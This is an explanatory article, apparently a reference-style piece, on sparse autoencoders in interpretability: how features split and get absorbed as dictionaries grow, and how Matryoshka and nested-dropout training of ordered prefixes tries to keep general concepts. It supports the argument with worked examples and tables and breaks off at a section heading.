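# Matryoshka and hierarchical sparse autoencoders

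## Why do sparse autoencoders lose general concepts as they grow?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal states of a larger one, hoping to break those states into parts a person can understand. SAEs are one of the main tools of mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse-engineer what trained networks compute. The standard design tends to let specific concepts crowd out general ones as researchers add units. Matryoshka SAEs, named after Russian nesting dolls, and other hierarchical designs try to keep both kinds of concept in a single autoencoder.

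A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each layer it computes a list of numbers, called the activation vector, for every token. Each number is the output of one neuron, and it rarely stands for a single concept. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a one-layer model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. A common explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction among the activations and letting the directions overlap. This works because features are sparse, meaning that only a few are present on any one token, so they seldom interfere with each other. A feature here is a concept or direction that researchers assume the model itself uses.

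### The parts of a sparse autoencoder

An SAE tries to undo the overlap. Its encoder turns an activation vector x into a longer list of numbers f, and its decoder turns f back into an approximation x̂ of the original:

f = σ(Ex + e)

x̂ = Df + d

Here E and D are matrices, e and d are vectors of constants, and σ is a function that sets most entries of f to zero and keeps the rest positive. Each entry of f is the activation of one hidden unit, called a latent. A latent fires when its activation is above zero, and it adds its decoder direction, one column of D, to the reconstruction in proportion to that activation. The latents make up the dictionary, and the number of latents is its width. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents on eight billion activation vectors from a layer of 512 neurons. Each latent is a candidate for a feature, but it may not match one.

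Training adjusts the matrices and constants to make the following loss small:

‖x − x̂‖² + λS(f)

The squared distance measures reconstruction error, S(f) penalizes using many latents at once, and λ sets the weight of that penalty. Researchers want to limit L0, the average number of latents active on one input. Because a count changes in jumps, it provides no gradient for training, so early SAEs used the L1 norm instead, which is the sum of the entries of f. The L1 penalty makes f sparser, but it also shrinks the remaining entries, which harms reconstruction. Training could also lower the penalty without making f sparser, by shrinking f and enlarging D to compensate, so Bricken and colleagues fixed the length of every decoder direction at one.

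The TopK rule drops the penalty and keeps only the k largest entries for each input. L0 is then exactly k, so a token that carries almost no information gets as many latents as a complicated one. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) instead keeps the B × k largest entries across a batch of B inputs and sets the rest to zero, so L0 averages k but can vary between inputs. On OpenAI's GPT-2 Small, some tokens had more than 80 active latents and others, mostly the marker that opens a text, had only one. At an L0 of 32, BatchTopK reconstructed activations more accurately than TopK on both GPT-2 Small and Google's Gemma 2 2B. After training, a fixed threshold replaces the batch rule so that an input's active latents don't depend on the other inputs in its batch. The threshold is estimated by averaging the smallest entry kept in each of many batches.

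### Splitting, absorption and composition

Bricken and colleagues were the first to describe feature splitting, in which several specific latents replace one general latent as the dictionary grows. With 512 latents, one latent responded to base64, a way of writing binary data as ordinary characters. With 4,096 latents, three did, and with 16,384, many more did. Of the three, one responded more to letters, another responded more to digits, and the third fired on strings that decode to readable text. Bricken and colleagues saw splitting mostly as a gain in resolution. They conjectured that an unlimited dictionary would return some idealised set of features, and that a small dictionary summarises that set.

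When a general latent splits into specific ones, it disappears from the larger dictionary. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a latent for punctuation marks that splits into latents for commas, full stops and question marks. Each of these is easy to interpret, but the language model may well use the general concept, which no longer has its own latent. The punctuation direction remains only as a component of each specific latent's decoder direction, so a researcher who looks at which latents fire will not see it.

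Feature absorption is harder to notice, because the general latent is still there but doesn't fire on cases that a more specific latent has taken over. Bussmann and colleagues found a clear case in a small model trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. Their 300-latent dictionary had a latent for female words, which fired on "she", "her", "girl" and names such as Lily and Sue. In the 1,000-latent dictionary, the corresponding latent no longer fired on "Lily" or "Sue", and each of those names had its own latent.

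Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), who coined the term "absorption" in *A is for Absorption*, consider it worse than plain splitting. When a latent for words beginning with L splits into one for capital L and one for small l, a researcher can find both and recombine them. Arbitrary exceptions to a latent are harder to notice. Someone who inspects its strongest examples will write a sensible description that is wrong in cases nobody thought to check. That is a serious defect if the latent is supposed to flag bias or deception wherever they occur.

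Feature composition can occur even when neither concept is more general than the other. Colour and shape vary independently, yet an SAE may learn a latent for "red triangle" instead of one for "red" and one for "triangle". Merging them reduces the number of latents that fire. With three colours and three shapes, an SAE can use six separate latents, two of which fire on each coloured shape, or nine combined latents, only one of which fires. Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder, a meta-SAE, on the decoder directions of an SAE and found signs that such merging is common.

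### A worked example

An example with two features shows why sparsity favors a hole in a general latent, meaning that the latent stays off on some inputs that contain its concept. Let p be the direction of a parent feature and c the direction of a child feature, which is present only when the parent is, as "Lily" is present only when "female name" is. The directions p and c are orthogonal unit vectors. The input is p with probability 0.3, p + c with probability 0.1, and zero otherwise.

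A faithful dictionary has one latent for the parent feature and one for the child, with decoder directions p and c, and each latent fires whenever its feature is present. An absorbing dictionary also has two latents. Its parent latent has the decoder direction p but the encoder direction p − c. This latent computes 1 on the input p and fires, but it computes 1 − 1 = 0 on p + c and does not fire. The child latent fires only on p + c and has the decoder direction p + c, so it reconstructs that input by itself.

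| Input | Probability | Faithful dictionary | Absorbing dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|
| zero | 0.6 | nothing fires | nothing fires |
| p | 0.3 | parent | parent |
| p + c | 0.1 | parent and child | child only |
| Expected L0 | | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Reconstruction error | | 0 | 0 |

Both dictionaries reconstruct every input exactly, but the faithful one has an expected L0 of 0.3 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.5, and the absorbing one has 0.3 × 1 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.4. Any loss that penalizes active latents, however slightly, is therefore lower for the absorbing dictionary.

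Chanin and colleagues proved that a continuous path joins the two dictionaries, so training can move gradually from one to the other. Along this path, the parent's encoder direction is p − δc and the child's decoder direction is c + δp, with δ going from 0 to 1. The error stays at zero throughout, while the L1 penalty, 0.1 × (2 − δ) + 0.3 with these probabilities, falls steadily from 0.5 to 0.4. Their proof does not restrict the length of the decoder directions. If every decoder direction must have length one, the child latent has to fire at about 1.41 to produce p + c, and the penalty ends near 0.44, still below 0.5.

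Replacing the penalty with a fixed budget does not help either. Suppose BatchTopK allows 40 active latents per 100 inputs. The absorbing dictionary needs exactly 40, but the faithful one needs 50. BatchTopK therefore deletes ten activations it should keep, and each deletion leaves a squared error of one.

Chanin and colleagues trained a four-latent SAE on inputs built from four features at right angles to each other. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all of them. When one feature could occur only together with another, the parent latent failed to fire in the joint cases, as predicted, and the child latent's decoder direction included the parent's. The effect was weaker but still present in less tidy data. When the parent's strength varied a little, its latent fired at about 0.22 in a joint case that called for 1, and it did not fire when the parent was weaker than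 usual. When the child appeared without its parent one time in twenty, the parent latent still fired at only 0.67 in the joint cases. So absorption does not require a strict hierarchy, and in real dictionaries it probably comes in degrees.

It is less clear how far the argument extends beyond such examples. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, note that the proof compares dictionaries along a single path and does not show that the best dictionary overall absorbs. Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, partly fills this gap for an idealised SAE with an L1 penalty and the best possible f for every input. Dorrell showed that if one latent fires only when another is active, as "Labrador" does with "dog", the two cannot both belong to an optimum, even a local one, unless their directions coincide. Splitting and absorption both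 avoid this problem by making the latents mutually exclusive. In the absorbing dictionary above, for example, the latents amount to "p without c" and "p with c".

Dorrell then looked for forbidden pairs in an SAE trained on GPT-2 Small and found none among about 14 million pairs. They did appear when the same SAE processed French or German Wikipedia or computer code, none of which it had been trained on. So the absence of a general "dog" latent from a dictionary is poor evidence that the language model lacks the concept, because a standard SAE tends to remove the pair whether or not the model has it.

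Training can also miss the optimum, so the arithmetic shows which way the loss pushes but not necessarily where a given run ends up. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026) reports 200 fits to synthetic data with nested features. Reconstruction was nearly perfect, but none of the fits recovered the full set of features or merged parent and child in the predicted way.

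### Why width makes it worse

In the worked example, a dictionary with one latent cannot produce a hole, because there is no child latent to take anything over. The latent fires whenever p is present, though its direction leans towards c. This distortion is called hedging, and *Feature Hedging* (2025) finds that it is more severe in narrower SAEs. Adding a second latent makes absorption possible. If p instead never occurs alone but always with one of four children, each with probability 0.1, a faithful dictionary uses five latents and has an L0 of 0.8. Four latents with the decoder directions p + c₁ to p + c₄ reconstruct the input equally well at an L0 of 0.4, but none of them represents the parent alone. Absorption has then become splitting, which requires enough latents to give every child its own.

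Composition, where one latent represents a combination of concepts, also requires a wide dictionary. Ten colours and ten shapes take twenty latents if each colour and shape has its own, but a hundred if each latent represents a colour-shape pair.

Splitting can occur even where there are no finer concepts to find. Shi and colleagues describe an example from Makelov and colleagues in which the data are two round clouds of points in 100 dimensions. A randomly built dictionary of 1,000 latents had a lower loss than the best dictionary of two, for every penalty weight up to about 7. In Dorrell's idealised setting, splitting can continue until each data point has its own latent, because whenever two latents fire on the same point, a spare latent aligned with that point could replace them with a lower loss.

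A strong enough sparsity penalty may limit this process. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) describes a 64-neuron network trained on small logic puzzles, where the number of features that SAEs found levelled off as the dictionary grew, unless the penalty was too weak, in which case the number kept rising. The puzzles put a known limit on the number of meaningful features, but nobody knows the limit for a language model, so the count alone cannot show whether additional latents represent new features or split old ones.

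Evidence from real models suggests that SAEs often split general concepts as they grow. According to Bussmann and colleagues, Leask and colleagues found that when they doubled a dictionary's width, only about a third of the latents in the larger one represented new concepts. The others represented much the same information as the smaller dictionary, more sparsely. Chanin and colleagues checked whether latents for a word's first letter fire on every word they should. They found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, hundreds in all, with higher rates in wider and sparser ones. Letting more latents fire is an imperfect remedy, because at high L0 the first-letter latents also tended to fire on words that start with other letters.

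This leaves no good choice of width. In the TinyStories case, the 300-latent dictionary has an intact latent for female words but none for Lily, while the 1,000-latent dictionary has a latent for Lily but a damaged one for female words. A larger SAE reaches a lower training loss, but Bussmann and colleagues point out that it often performs worse on practical tasks. The usual advice has been to train SAEs at a range of widths and evaluate each one. That takes a lot of compute, and it puts the general and specific latents in separate dictionaries, with nothing in the training to connect them.

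## Where did the idea of training ordered prefixes come from?

One way to connect a small dictionary to a large one is to nest them, so that the small dictionary is the first m latents of the large one. Those latents form a prefix, and training has to make the prefix work without the latents that follow it. Researchers had been training nested prefixes for about ten years, mostly to get shorter codes for search and compression, before anyone tried it on SAEs.

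### Nested dropout

An ordinary autoencoder passes its input through a narrow hidden layer and reconstructs the input from there. Its hidden units have no natural order, because swapping two units along with their weights leaves the output unchanged. If the encoder and decoder are linear, the decoder can undo any invertible mixing of the units, so infinitely many solutions are equally good. In *Learning Ordered Representations with Nested Dropout*, Rippel, Gelbart and Adams (2014) aimed to remove this freedom by deciding in advance how much information each unit should carry.

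They adapted dropout, a standard technique that switches off hidden units at random during training, each independently of the others. Nested dropout instead draws a single cut-off b and switches off every unit after it. Unit j therefore never appears without units 1 to j − 1. With K units, the loss is an average over cut-offs:

C = p(1)·C₁ + p(2)·C₂ + … + p(K)·C_K

Here C_b is the reconstruction error when only the first b units are on, and p(b) is the probability of drawing b as the cut-off. The first unit is on in every draw, often with few others, so training pushes it towards whatever reduces the error most. The second unit is on only when the first is, so it lowers the loss most by reconstructing what the first leaves out.

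For linear autoencoders, this ordering can be described exactly using principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction along which data vary most, then the direction of greatest remaining variance at right angles to the first, and so on. An ordinary linear autoencoder with K units finds the space spanned by the first K of these directions, but not the directions themselves. Rippel and colleagues proved that nested dropout also finds the directions, in order of decreasing variance, if the decoder's directions have length one and are at right angles to each other, and every cut-off has some chance of being drawn.

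Suppose the data vary along three perpendicular axes with variances 9, 4 and 1, and the autoencoder has two units. Any two perpendicular directions in the plane of the first two axes leave an error of 1, so the ordinary loss is the same for all such pairs. With only the first unit on, the error is 4 + 1 = 5 if its direction lies along the first axis, and 7.5 if it lies halfway between the first two axes. If both cut-offs are equally likely, the nested loss is 3 in the first case and 4.25 in the second. Choosing the first axis doesn't increase the error when both units are on. The proof relies on the same fact, that the PCA solution has the lowest possible error at every cut-off, so every optimum of the nested loss is also an optimum of the ordinary one.

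Training is harder than the theorem suggests. Rippel and colleagues drew cut-offs from a geometric distribution, p(b) = ρ^(b−1)(1 − ρ), so the chance of reaching a unit falls exponentially with its position. In a 100-unit autoencoder trained on small photographs with ρ = 0.9, the cut-off falls beyond unit 50 about once in 200 draws and reaches unit 100 about three times in 100,000. A unit is updated only when the cut-off reaches it, so the late units barely learn. Rippel and colleagues addressed this with unit sweeping. An early unit is nearly insensitive to units far behind it, so it converges first, and training can then freeze it, drop its gradients and move on to the next. They also scaled each unit's weight penalty to the size of its reconstruction signal, because a uniform penalty would have outweighed the weak signal of the late units.

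According to *σ-PCA* (2023), sweeping takes more computation than the random version when there are many components. The random draw is also not the only cause of slow learning. Bao, Lucas and colleagues (2020), in *Regularized linear autoencoders recover the principal components, eventually*, replaced the draw with its exact average and still saw slow convergence. The network learned the right space quickly, and the reconstruction error fell with it, but the individual directions took far longer to rotate into place, and the problem grew with the number of units. The training loss hardly reflected this delay, so a low reconstruction error is weak evidence that a nested model has finished sorting its units.

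Rippel and colleagues wanted ordered codes because they make search faster. If the first bits of a code carry the most information, a search can follow them down a binary tree and stop once few candidates remain. With 2,048-bit codes for a million images, a query took 200 microseconds on average, about 15,000 times faster than scanning the whole database.

### Matryoshka representation learning

The name "Matryoshka" comes from *Matryoshka Representation Learning* (Kusupati, Bhatt and colleagues, 2022), a paper on embeddings, the lists of numbers that a network computes for an image or a text so that other software can classify it or compare it with others. Short embeddings take less space to store and less compute to search, but truncating an ordinary embedding works badly because training tends to spread the information over all its coordinates.

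Their method trains several lengths at once. Let z be the full embedding of an input with label y, and let z₁:ₘ be its first m coordinates. The loss for that input is

Σ c_m · ℓ(W_m z₁:ₘ, y), summed over m in M

where ℓ is the usual classification loss, W_m is a linear classifier for length m, and c_m is the weight of that length. For ResNet-50, an image network with 2,048-number embeddings, M held nine lengths that double from 8 to 2,048, and every weight was 1. Nested dropout draws one cut-off at a time, whereas this loss adds up a few fixed ones at every step, so even the last coordinates always receive a gradient. The weighting is still uneven. The first eight coordinates take part in all nine terms, and the last 1,024 in only one.

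Kusupati and colleagues used ImageNet-1K, a set of about 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes, to compare the prefixes with networks trained separately at each length. The table gives the percentage of images classified correctly.

| Length | Matryoshka prefix | Matryoshka prefix, shared classifier | Separately trained network | Random coordinates of an ordinary embedding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
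| 8 | 66.6 | 56.7 | 65.3 | 4.6 |
| 32 | 75.0 | 74.5 | 74.6 | 27.2 |
| 128 | 76.3 | 75.8 | 75.3 | 65.7 |
| 2,048 | 76.8 | 76.5 | 76.9 | 76.9 |

One network thus replaced nine, with almost no loss at full length. Lengths between the trained ones also worked well. The version with a shared classifier, which uses the first m columns of a single matrix for each length m, lost ten points at length 8. A Matryoshka SAE resembles this version because all its prefixes share one decoder.

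Kusupati and colleagues tested retrieval by searching for images of the same class as a query. They ranked the whole database by the first 16 coordinates and then re-ranked the best 200 images by all 2,048. This was as accurate as searching with full embeddings, took about 128 times less arithmetic, and ran about 14 times faster on real hardware. On a harder database of 4.2 million images, the first pass needed 64 coordinates, and the measured speed-up was only about six times. For classification, a system that began with eight coordinates and added more only if its confidence was low needed about 37 on average to match a separately trained 512-coordinate network.

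The method has since become routine engineering. The system in *Large Scale Retrieval for the LinkedIn Feed using Causal Language Models* (2025), for example, averages its training loss over several embedding lengths. In *Matryoshka Language Model Suites*, Godey and Artzi (2026) nested whole language models of 500 million, 1.5 billion and 3 billion parameters inside one network. Training them together used 36% less compute than training three separate models, and their average benchmark accuracy was within half a point of the separate models'. Other researchers now question the fixed order of coordinates. *SpecMRL* (2026) replaces it with an order learned during training. In *Eigenfunction Extraction for Ordered Representation Learning*, Varıcı, Tsai and colleagues (2025) describe how to get ordered coordinates either through nesting or by extracting them from an embedding after training.

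### What carries over to sparse dictionaries

Bussmann and colleagues applied Kusupati and colleagues' nesting to reconstruction by summing the errors of several prefixes of one dictionary. This should discourage absorption. If a short prefix has a latent for female words but none for "Lily", no later latent can make up for the general one failing to fire on "Lily" in that prefix's reconstruction.

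The prefix lengths determine how much order the training imposes. Talukder, Chlenski and Pe'er (2026), in *Objective-Specific Privileged Bases via Full-Prefix Matryoshka Learning*, proved that a linear autoencoder recovers the ordered PCA directions when the loss includes every prefix length. With spaced lengths such as 2, 4 and 8, the loss fixes the space that each block (the units between one prefix and the next) covers, but the directions inside a block can still rotate. An SAE has less freedom, since rotating its latents would usually make them less sparse, but it can still reorder latents within a block without changing the loss, so a latent's position inside its block carries no information. Peter and Søgaard (2025), in *Empirical Evaluation of Progressive Coding for Sparse Autoencoders*, found that the average squared activation in their Matryoshka SAEs formed one plateau per block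 when the prefixes were fixed, and was concentrated in the first latents when the prefixes were drawn at random.

In *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency*, Wang, Quach and colleagues (2025) gave every latent its own cut-off, as nested dropout does. They state a counterpart to the PCA theorem. If every input is an exact sum of a few true features, and the features are independent enough for that sum to be unique, the nested loss should recover the features in order of how often they occur. In a test with 100 synthetic features in 80 dimensions, the rank correlation between the learned and the true order was 0.73, against 0.12 for a Matryoshka SAE with five fixed prefixes. This test used unit sweeping, which freezes one more latent at regular intervals. On Gemma 2 2B, without unit sweeping, separate training runs agreed more than Matryoshka runs did on the order of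 the latents, but less on the latents themselves, except for the earliest ones.

The theorem rests on a lemma that any optimum of the nested loss is also an optimum for the full dictionary. This is true of PCA but can fail for an SAE, whose activations cannot be negative. In the worked example, the input is p with probability 0.3 and p + c with probability 0.1. Suppose the SAE has two latents and a prefix of one. If the first latent has the direction p, the prefix has an expected squared error of 0.1, because it misses c whenever c occurs. The best single direction leans about 17 degrees towards c and reduces the error to 0.07. But the second latent would then have to remove some c from one input and add some to the other, which it cannot do with non-negative activations. The optimum of the nested loss is therefore a compromise in which neither the prefix nor the full dictionary is as good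 as it could be alone.

### Ordering by information and ordering by generality

Both older methods put the most useful coordinates first, and which coordinates are most useful depends on the training objective. Talukder and colleagues showed this by replacing reconstruction error with a measure of how well the coordinates separate labelled classes. In theory, the nested scheme then recovers the directions that best separate the classes instead of the directions of greatest variance, and it did so almost perfectly on synthetic data.

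Neither method guarantees that a coordinate stands for something a person could name. In the Matryoshka loss, a classifier uses the first eight coordinates together and can undo any mixing among them. The nearest thing to evidence of generality is a test in which Kusupati and colleagues grouped the ImageNet classes into 31 broad categories. Short prefixes lost much less accuracy on the broad categories than on the fine classes. But separately trained small embeddings showed the same pattern, so small size explains it at least as well as nesting. The test also measured whole embeddings, not single coordinates.

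For SAEs, Bussmann and colleagues also claim that early latents come to represent general concepts and later ones specific concepts. This is plausible because a parent feature occurs at least as often as its child, so if the two are about equally strong, a latent for the parent removes at least as much error. A short prefix should therefore favour the parent.

The argument weakens when strengths differ, because squared error grows with the square of a feature's strength. Leaving out a general feature that occurs on 10% of tokens with strength 1 adds 0.1 to the average squared error. Leaving out an unrelated, specific feature that occurs on 1% of tokens with strength 5 adds 0.25, so a short prefix would favour the specific one. In ordinary SAEs trained on Gemma 2 2B, Peter and Søgaard found that keeping the latents with the highest mean squared activation gave better reconstructions at every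 size than keeping those that fired most often.

Sorting after training also separates the two kinds of order, because it ranks latents by information without changing them. If a general latent has split, reordering the latents won't restore it. Nested training can change what the latents represent, and in Peter and Søgaard's comparison it gave better reconstructions than sorting did at every prefix size.

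They tested interpretability by having a language model write a description of each latent and then predict the latent's activations from it. For Matryoshka SAEs, the correlation between predicted and real activations averaged 0.74 in the innermost prefix and 0.57 in the outermost, but ordinary SAEs scored higher overall. Latents score well on this test if they are easy to predict, and a latent for one specific word can be as predictable as a latent for a broad concept. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) also describes early latents as broad and frequent, but warns that latents within a prefix can still be redundant, merge several concepts or be hard to interpret.

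## How is a Matryoshka sparse autoencoder trained?

A Matryoshka SAE has the same encoder and decoder as an ordinary SAE, and only the loss differs. The designer chooses a set M of prefix sizes, the largest of which is the full width of the dictionary. The reconstruction from the first m latents is

x̂ₘ = D₁:ₘ f₁:ₘ + d

where f₁:ₘ holds the activations of those latents and D₁:ₘ holds their decoder directions. Bussmann and colleagues train the SAE to make the following loss small:

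(Σ ‖x − x̂ₘ‖², summed over m in M) + αA

If M contains only the full width, this is the loss of an ordinary BatchTopK SAE. The loss needs no sparsity penalty, because BatchTopK already limits how many latents are active.

The last term, with weight α, is an auxiliary loss that Bussmann and colleagues took from earlier work on TopK SAEs. Dead latents have stopped firing, so they get no gradient from the reconstruction errors. The auxiliary loss gives them one by training them to predict the error left by the active latents. In a nested dictionary, it matters which error they are trained to predict, because the full dictionary leaves only a small one, while a dead latent near the front should learn from the much larger error left by the short prefixes. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, a benchmark built on artificial data with known features, found that Matryoshka SAEs did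 worse at low L0, probably because of dead latents, and introduced an auxiliary loss for each prefix.

### One training step

Bussmann and colleagues used 65,536 latents for Gemma 2 2B, with prefixes of 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536. Each training step used a batch of 2,048 activation vectors.

1. The encoder computes all 65,536 activations for every vector, once.
2. BatchTopK runs once over the whole dictionary. With an average L0 of 40, it keeps the 81,920 largest activations in the batch, whichever block they belong to, and sets the rest to zero.
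3. The reconstruction starts as the constant vector d.
4. The decoder adds the contribution of the first block, latents 1 to 2,048, and the program records the squared error.
5. The decoder adds the second block to the same running reconstruction, and the program records the error again. The other three blocks follow in the same way.
6. The program sums the five errors with equal weight, adds the auxiliary loss and updates all the weights.

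Since each block's contribution enters a running total, the step repeats only the error calculation, though training still took about 50% longer than for an ordinary SAE. The blocks differ greatly in how often they count:

| Latents | Size of block | Errors that include the block |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2,048 | 2,048 | 5 |
| 2,049 to 6,144 | 4,096 | 4 |
| 6,145 to 14,336 | 8,192 | 3 |
| 14,337 to 30,720 | 16,384 | 2 |
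| 30,721 to 65,536 | 34,816 | 1 |

The gradient shows what this does to a single latent. Let dⱼ be the decoder direction of latent j. When latent j is active, the derivative of the summed errors with respect to its activation is

−2 dⱼ · Σ (x − x̂ₘ), summed over the prefixes m that contain j

A latent in the last block learns only from what the full dictionary has missed. A latent in the first block learns from the sum of all five residuals, and the largest of these comes from the shortest prefix, where no later latent has helped. (One variant stops the gradients between blocks, so that each block learns only from its own error.)

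BatchTopK does not fix how many latents can fire in each block, and the early latents make up most of those that do. In a smaller Matryoshka SAE with 36,864 latents and an average L0 of 32, Bussmann and colleagues found that the first 2,304 latents supplied about 22 of the 32. During training, a strong activation in the last block can displace a weak one in the first block from the batch's top activations. The later latents can therefore affect which early latents fire, even though a short prefix reconstructs the input without the later latents' directions. After training, a fixed threshold replaces the batch rule, so whether an early latent fires no longer depends on the later ones, and a user with limited compute can run a prefix as a smaller SAE.

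### What a first prefix of one latent changes

In the worked example, the input is the parent p with probability 0.3, parent and child together (p + c) with probability 0.1, and zero otherwise. An ordinary loss is lower for the absorbing dictionary, whose parent latent stays off when the input is p + c, because that dictionary has a lower L0.

Now let M contain the sizes 1 and 2, with the parent latent first, so the size-1 prefix contains only that latent. On p + c, the faithful parent latent reconstructs p but not c, so this prefix has a squared error of 1. The error is 2 with the absorbing parent latent, which reconstructs neither.

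| | Faithful dictionary | Absorbing dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| Prefix of one, error on p | 0 | 0 |
| Prefix of one, error on p + c | 1 | 2 |
| Prefix of one, expected error | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Both latents, expected error | 0 | 0 |
| Expected L0 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

The hole in the parent latent now adds 0.1 to the loss. Whether that is enough to prevent absorption depends on the sparsity penalty λ, the amount each active latent in the full dictionary adds to the loss. The faithful dictionary has a loss of 0.1 + 0.5λ and the absorbing one 0.2 + 0.4λ, so absorption gives the lower loss when λ exceeds 1. Without the short prefix, it did so for any λ above zero.

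A sparsity penalty of 1 per active latent is high here, because on p + c the child latent of the faithful dictionary lowers the full error by exactly 1. At any higher penalty, firing that latent increases the loss. *HiPACE* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) reaches the same threshold for a more general family of concepts, in which several children can be present at once and each adds its own direction of length α to the parent's. If the shortest prefix learns the parent direction, firing each child's latent adds λ to the loss and reduces the error by α². The paper presents this as a heuristic argument that depends on the parent being learned first. For an ordinary loss, it calculates that a single parent latent gives a lower loss than k separate child latents once λ exceeds α²k/(k − 1), which is 2α² for two children and 1.25α² for five. Nesting therefore protects parents, but children drop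 out at a lower penalty than under an ordinary loss.

The placement of the sparsity penalty also matters. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso write the general Matryoshka loss with a separate sparsity penalty on every prefix. In the example, the parent latent then adds λ to the loss twice each time it fires, once for the short prefix and once for the full dictionary. The total loss becomes 0.1 + 0.9λ for the faithful dictionary and 0.2 + 0.7λ for the absorbing one, so the absorbing dictionary has the lower loss when λ is above 0.5.

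An L1 penalty gives a more gradual result, because it falls as activations shrink and not only when a latent switches off. On the continuous path that Chanin and colleagues found between the two dictionaries, the parent latent's activation on p + c is 1 − δ. The prefix of one then leaves δp + c unreconstructed, so its expected error is 0.1(1 + δ²). The L1 penalty on the full dictionary is 0.1λδ lower than at δ = 0. The sum of this error and the penalty is lowest at δ = λ/2. With λ = 0.2, for example, the parent latent fires at 0.9 in the joint cases instead of 1. A nested loss with an L1 penalty should therefore leave a little absorption at any positive λ, in addition to the general shrinkage that L1 causes.

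BatchTopK has no λ, and Zhang and colleagues warn that a penalty per latent is not equivalent to a fixed budget, but the example can be worked through directly with a budget. With 50 active latents per 100 inputs, just enough for the faithful dictionary, the nested loss is 0.1 for that dictionary and 0.2 for the absorbing one. With a budget of 45, BatchTopK has to delete five activations from the faithful dictionary. If these belong to the child latent, the loss rises to 0.15, still below the absorbing dictionary's 0.2, and the two dictionaries tie at a budget of 40. If BatchTopK deletes parent activations instead, each deletion counts in both errors, and the dictionaries already tie at 45. A tight budget can therefore undo the protection against absorption, and how soon it does so depends on which latents fire more weakly.

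The calculation also assumed that the parent latent comes first. Suppose the child feature has strength s, so that the joint input is p + sc. If the first latent represents only the parent, the error on the short prefix is 0.1s². If the first latent fires only on the joint input, with the direction p + sc, the error is 0.3, because it misses the parent when it appears without the child. The second error is lower when s is greater than about 1.7. The next latent can then represent p in the remaining cases, which gives perfect reconstruction at an L0 of 0.4. For a child this strong, the nested loss therefore favors absorption, with the specific latent first.

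### Two versions in one month

Noa Nabeshima published a Matryoshka SAE in December 2024, citing nested dropout and Matryoshka representation learning. Working independently, Bussmann, Leask and Nanda published the same idea under the same name about a week later in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka SAEs* (2024). They credit Tom White with first suggesting that they apply Matryoshka representations to SAEs.

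Nabeshima worked on a four-layer model trained on TinyStories and used a sparsity penalty, with a controller that adjusted the penalty's weight until L0 reached its target. Each prefix had its own penalty. Nabeshima asked whether the method could be extended to TopK SAEs. Bussmann, Leask and Nanda had already done something close to that, using BatchTopK to train a dictionary of 36,864 latents on 500 million tokens with the much larger Gemma 2 2B. The five prefixes contained one sixteenth, one eighth, one quarter, one half and all of the latents.

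The two projects then merged. Bussmann and Nabeshima became joint first authors of a paper with Adam Karvonen and Neel Nanda, published at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2025. They used elements of both versions, with random prefixes and an L1 penalty in a small synthetic experiment and fixed prefixes with BatchTopK on Gemma 2 2B.

### Fixed or random prefixes

Nabeshima computed ten prefix losses per batch, one on the whole dictionary and nine on prefixes whose lengths were drawn from a truncated Pareto distribution. This distribution favors short prefixes, but its tail falls much more slowly than that of the geometric distribution in nested dropout. With the shape parameter of 0.5 that Bussmann and colleagues report for the synthetic experiment, the chance that a prefix extends past a given position roughly halves each time the position quadruples, for positions well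 short of the full width. Always including the full dictionary fixes the other weakness of nested dropout, which hardly ever trained the last units.

Wang and colleagues write the Matryoshka objective as an average of the prefix losses, weighted by each prefix's probability of being drawn. If the probabilities are equal, this average is the equally weighted sum of the losses divided by the number of prefixes, so both have the same minimum. Sampling a single prefix per step would only make the gradient noisier.

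Where the boundaries fall has more effect. In the worked example, the short prefix helped because it contained the parent latent without the child latent. If both latents lie in the same block, every prefix contains either both or neither, and the loss discourages absorption no more than an ordinary one does. With the published sizes, this applies to any parent and child that are both among the first 2,048 latents. Gemma 2 2B's activation vectors have 2,304 entries, so the first block is almost as wide as the vectors and has plenty of room for both. The random boundaries in Nabeshima's design can fall anywhere, and *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka SAEs* lists protection against absorption within blocks as a possible advantage of that design, along with having fewer sizes to choose by hand. But Nabeshima pointed out that a random prefix seldom ends exactly between two adjacent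 latents, and suspected that absorption could persist there.

Bussmann, Leask and Nanda expected training with fixed prefixes to be more stable and converge faster. The joint paper compared fixed and random prefixes on Gemma 2 2B, using 16,000 latents and three, five or ten prefixes. Random prefixes did about as well on most measures and slightly worse on two. Bussmann and colleagues chose fixed prefixes, partly because random sizes could complicate training across several GPUs, but acknowledged that their tests might not capture every aspect of quality. The comparison therefore provides little evidence about absorption inside a block, which was the main argument for random boundaries.

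Making the first prefixes very small also puts more boundaries near the front. The open SAE release *a bunch of matryoshka saes* has prefixes of 128, 512, 2,048, 8,192 and 32,768. Its developers made the first two much narrower than the language model's activation vector so that researchers could see which features an SAE learns first.

A reader of the December post proposed building the prefixes from active latents only. If latents 2, 17 and 103 fire on some input, the loss would score latent 2 alone, then 2 and 17, then all three. In the worked example, the faithful dictionary's error on p + c would be 1 with the parent latent alone and 0 with both latents. In the absorbing dictionary, only the child latent is active and it reconstructs the input perfectly, so the error would be 0 at the first prefix. The proposal would therefore reward absorption, because a parent latent that stops firing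 drops out of the prefixes. The prefixes have to include inactive latents for the loss to penalize a parent latent that fails to fire.

### Reordering the latents

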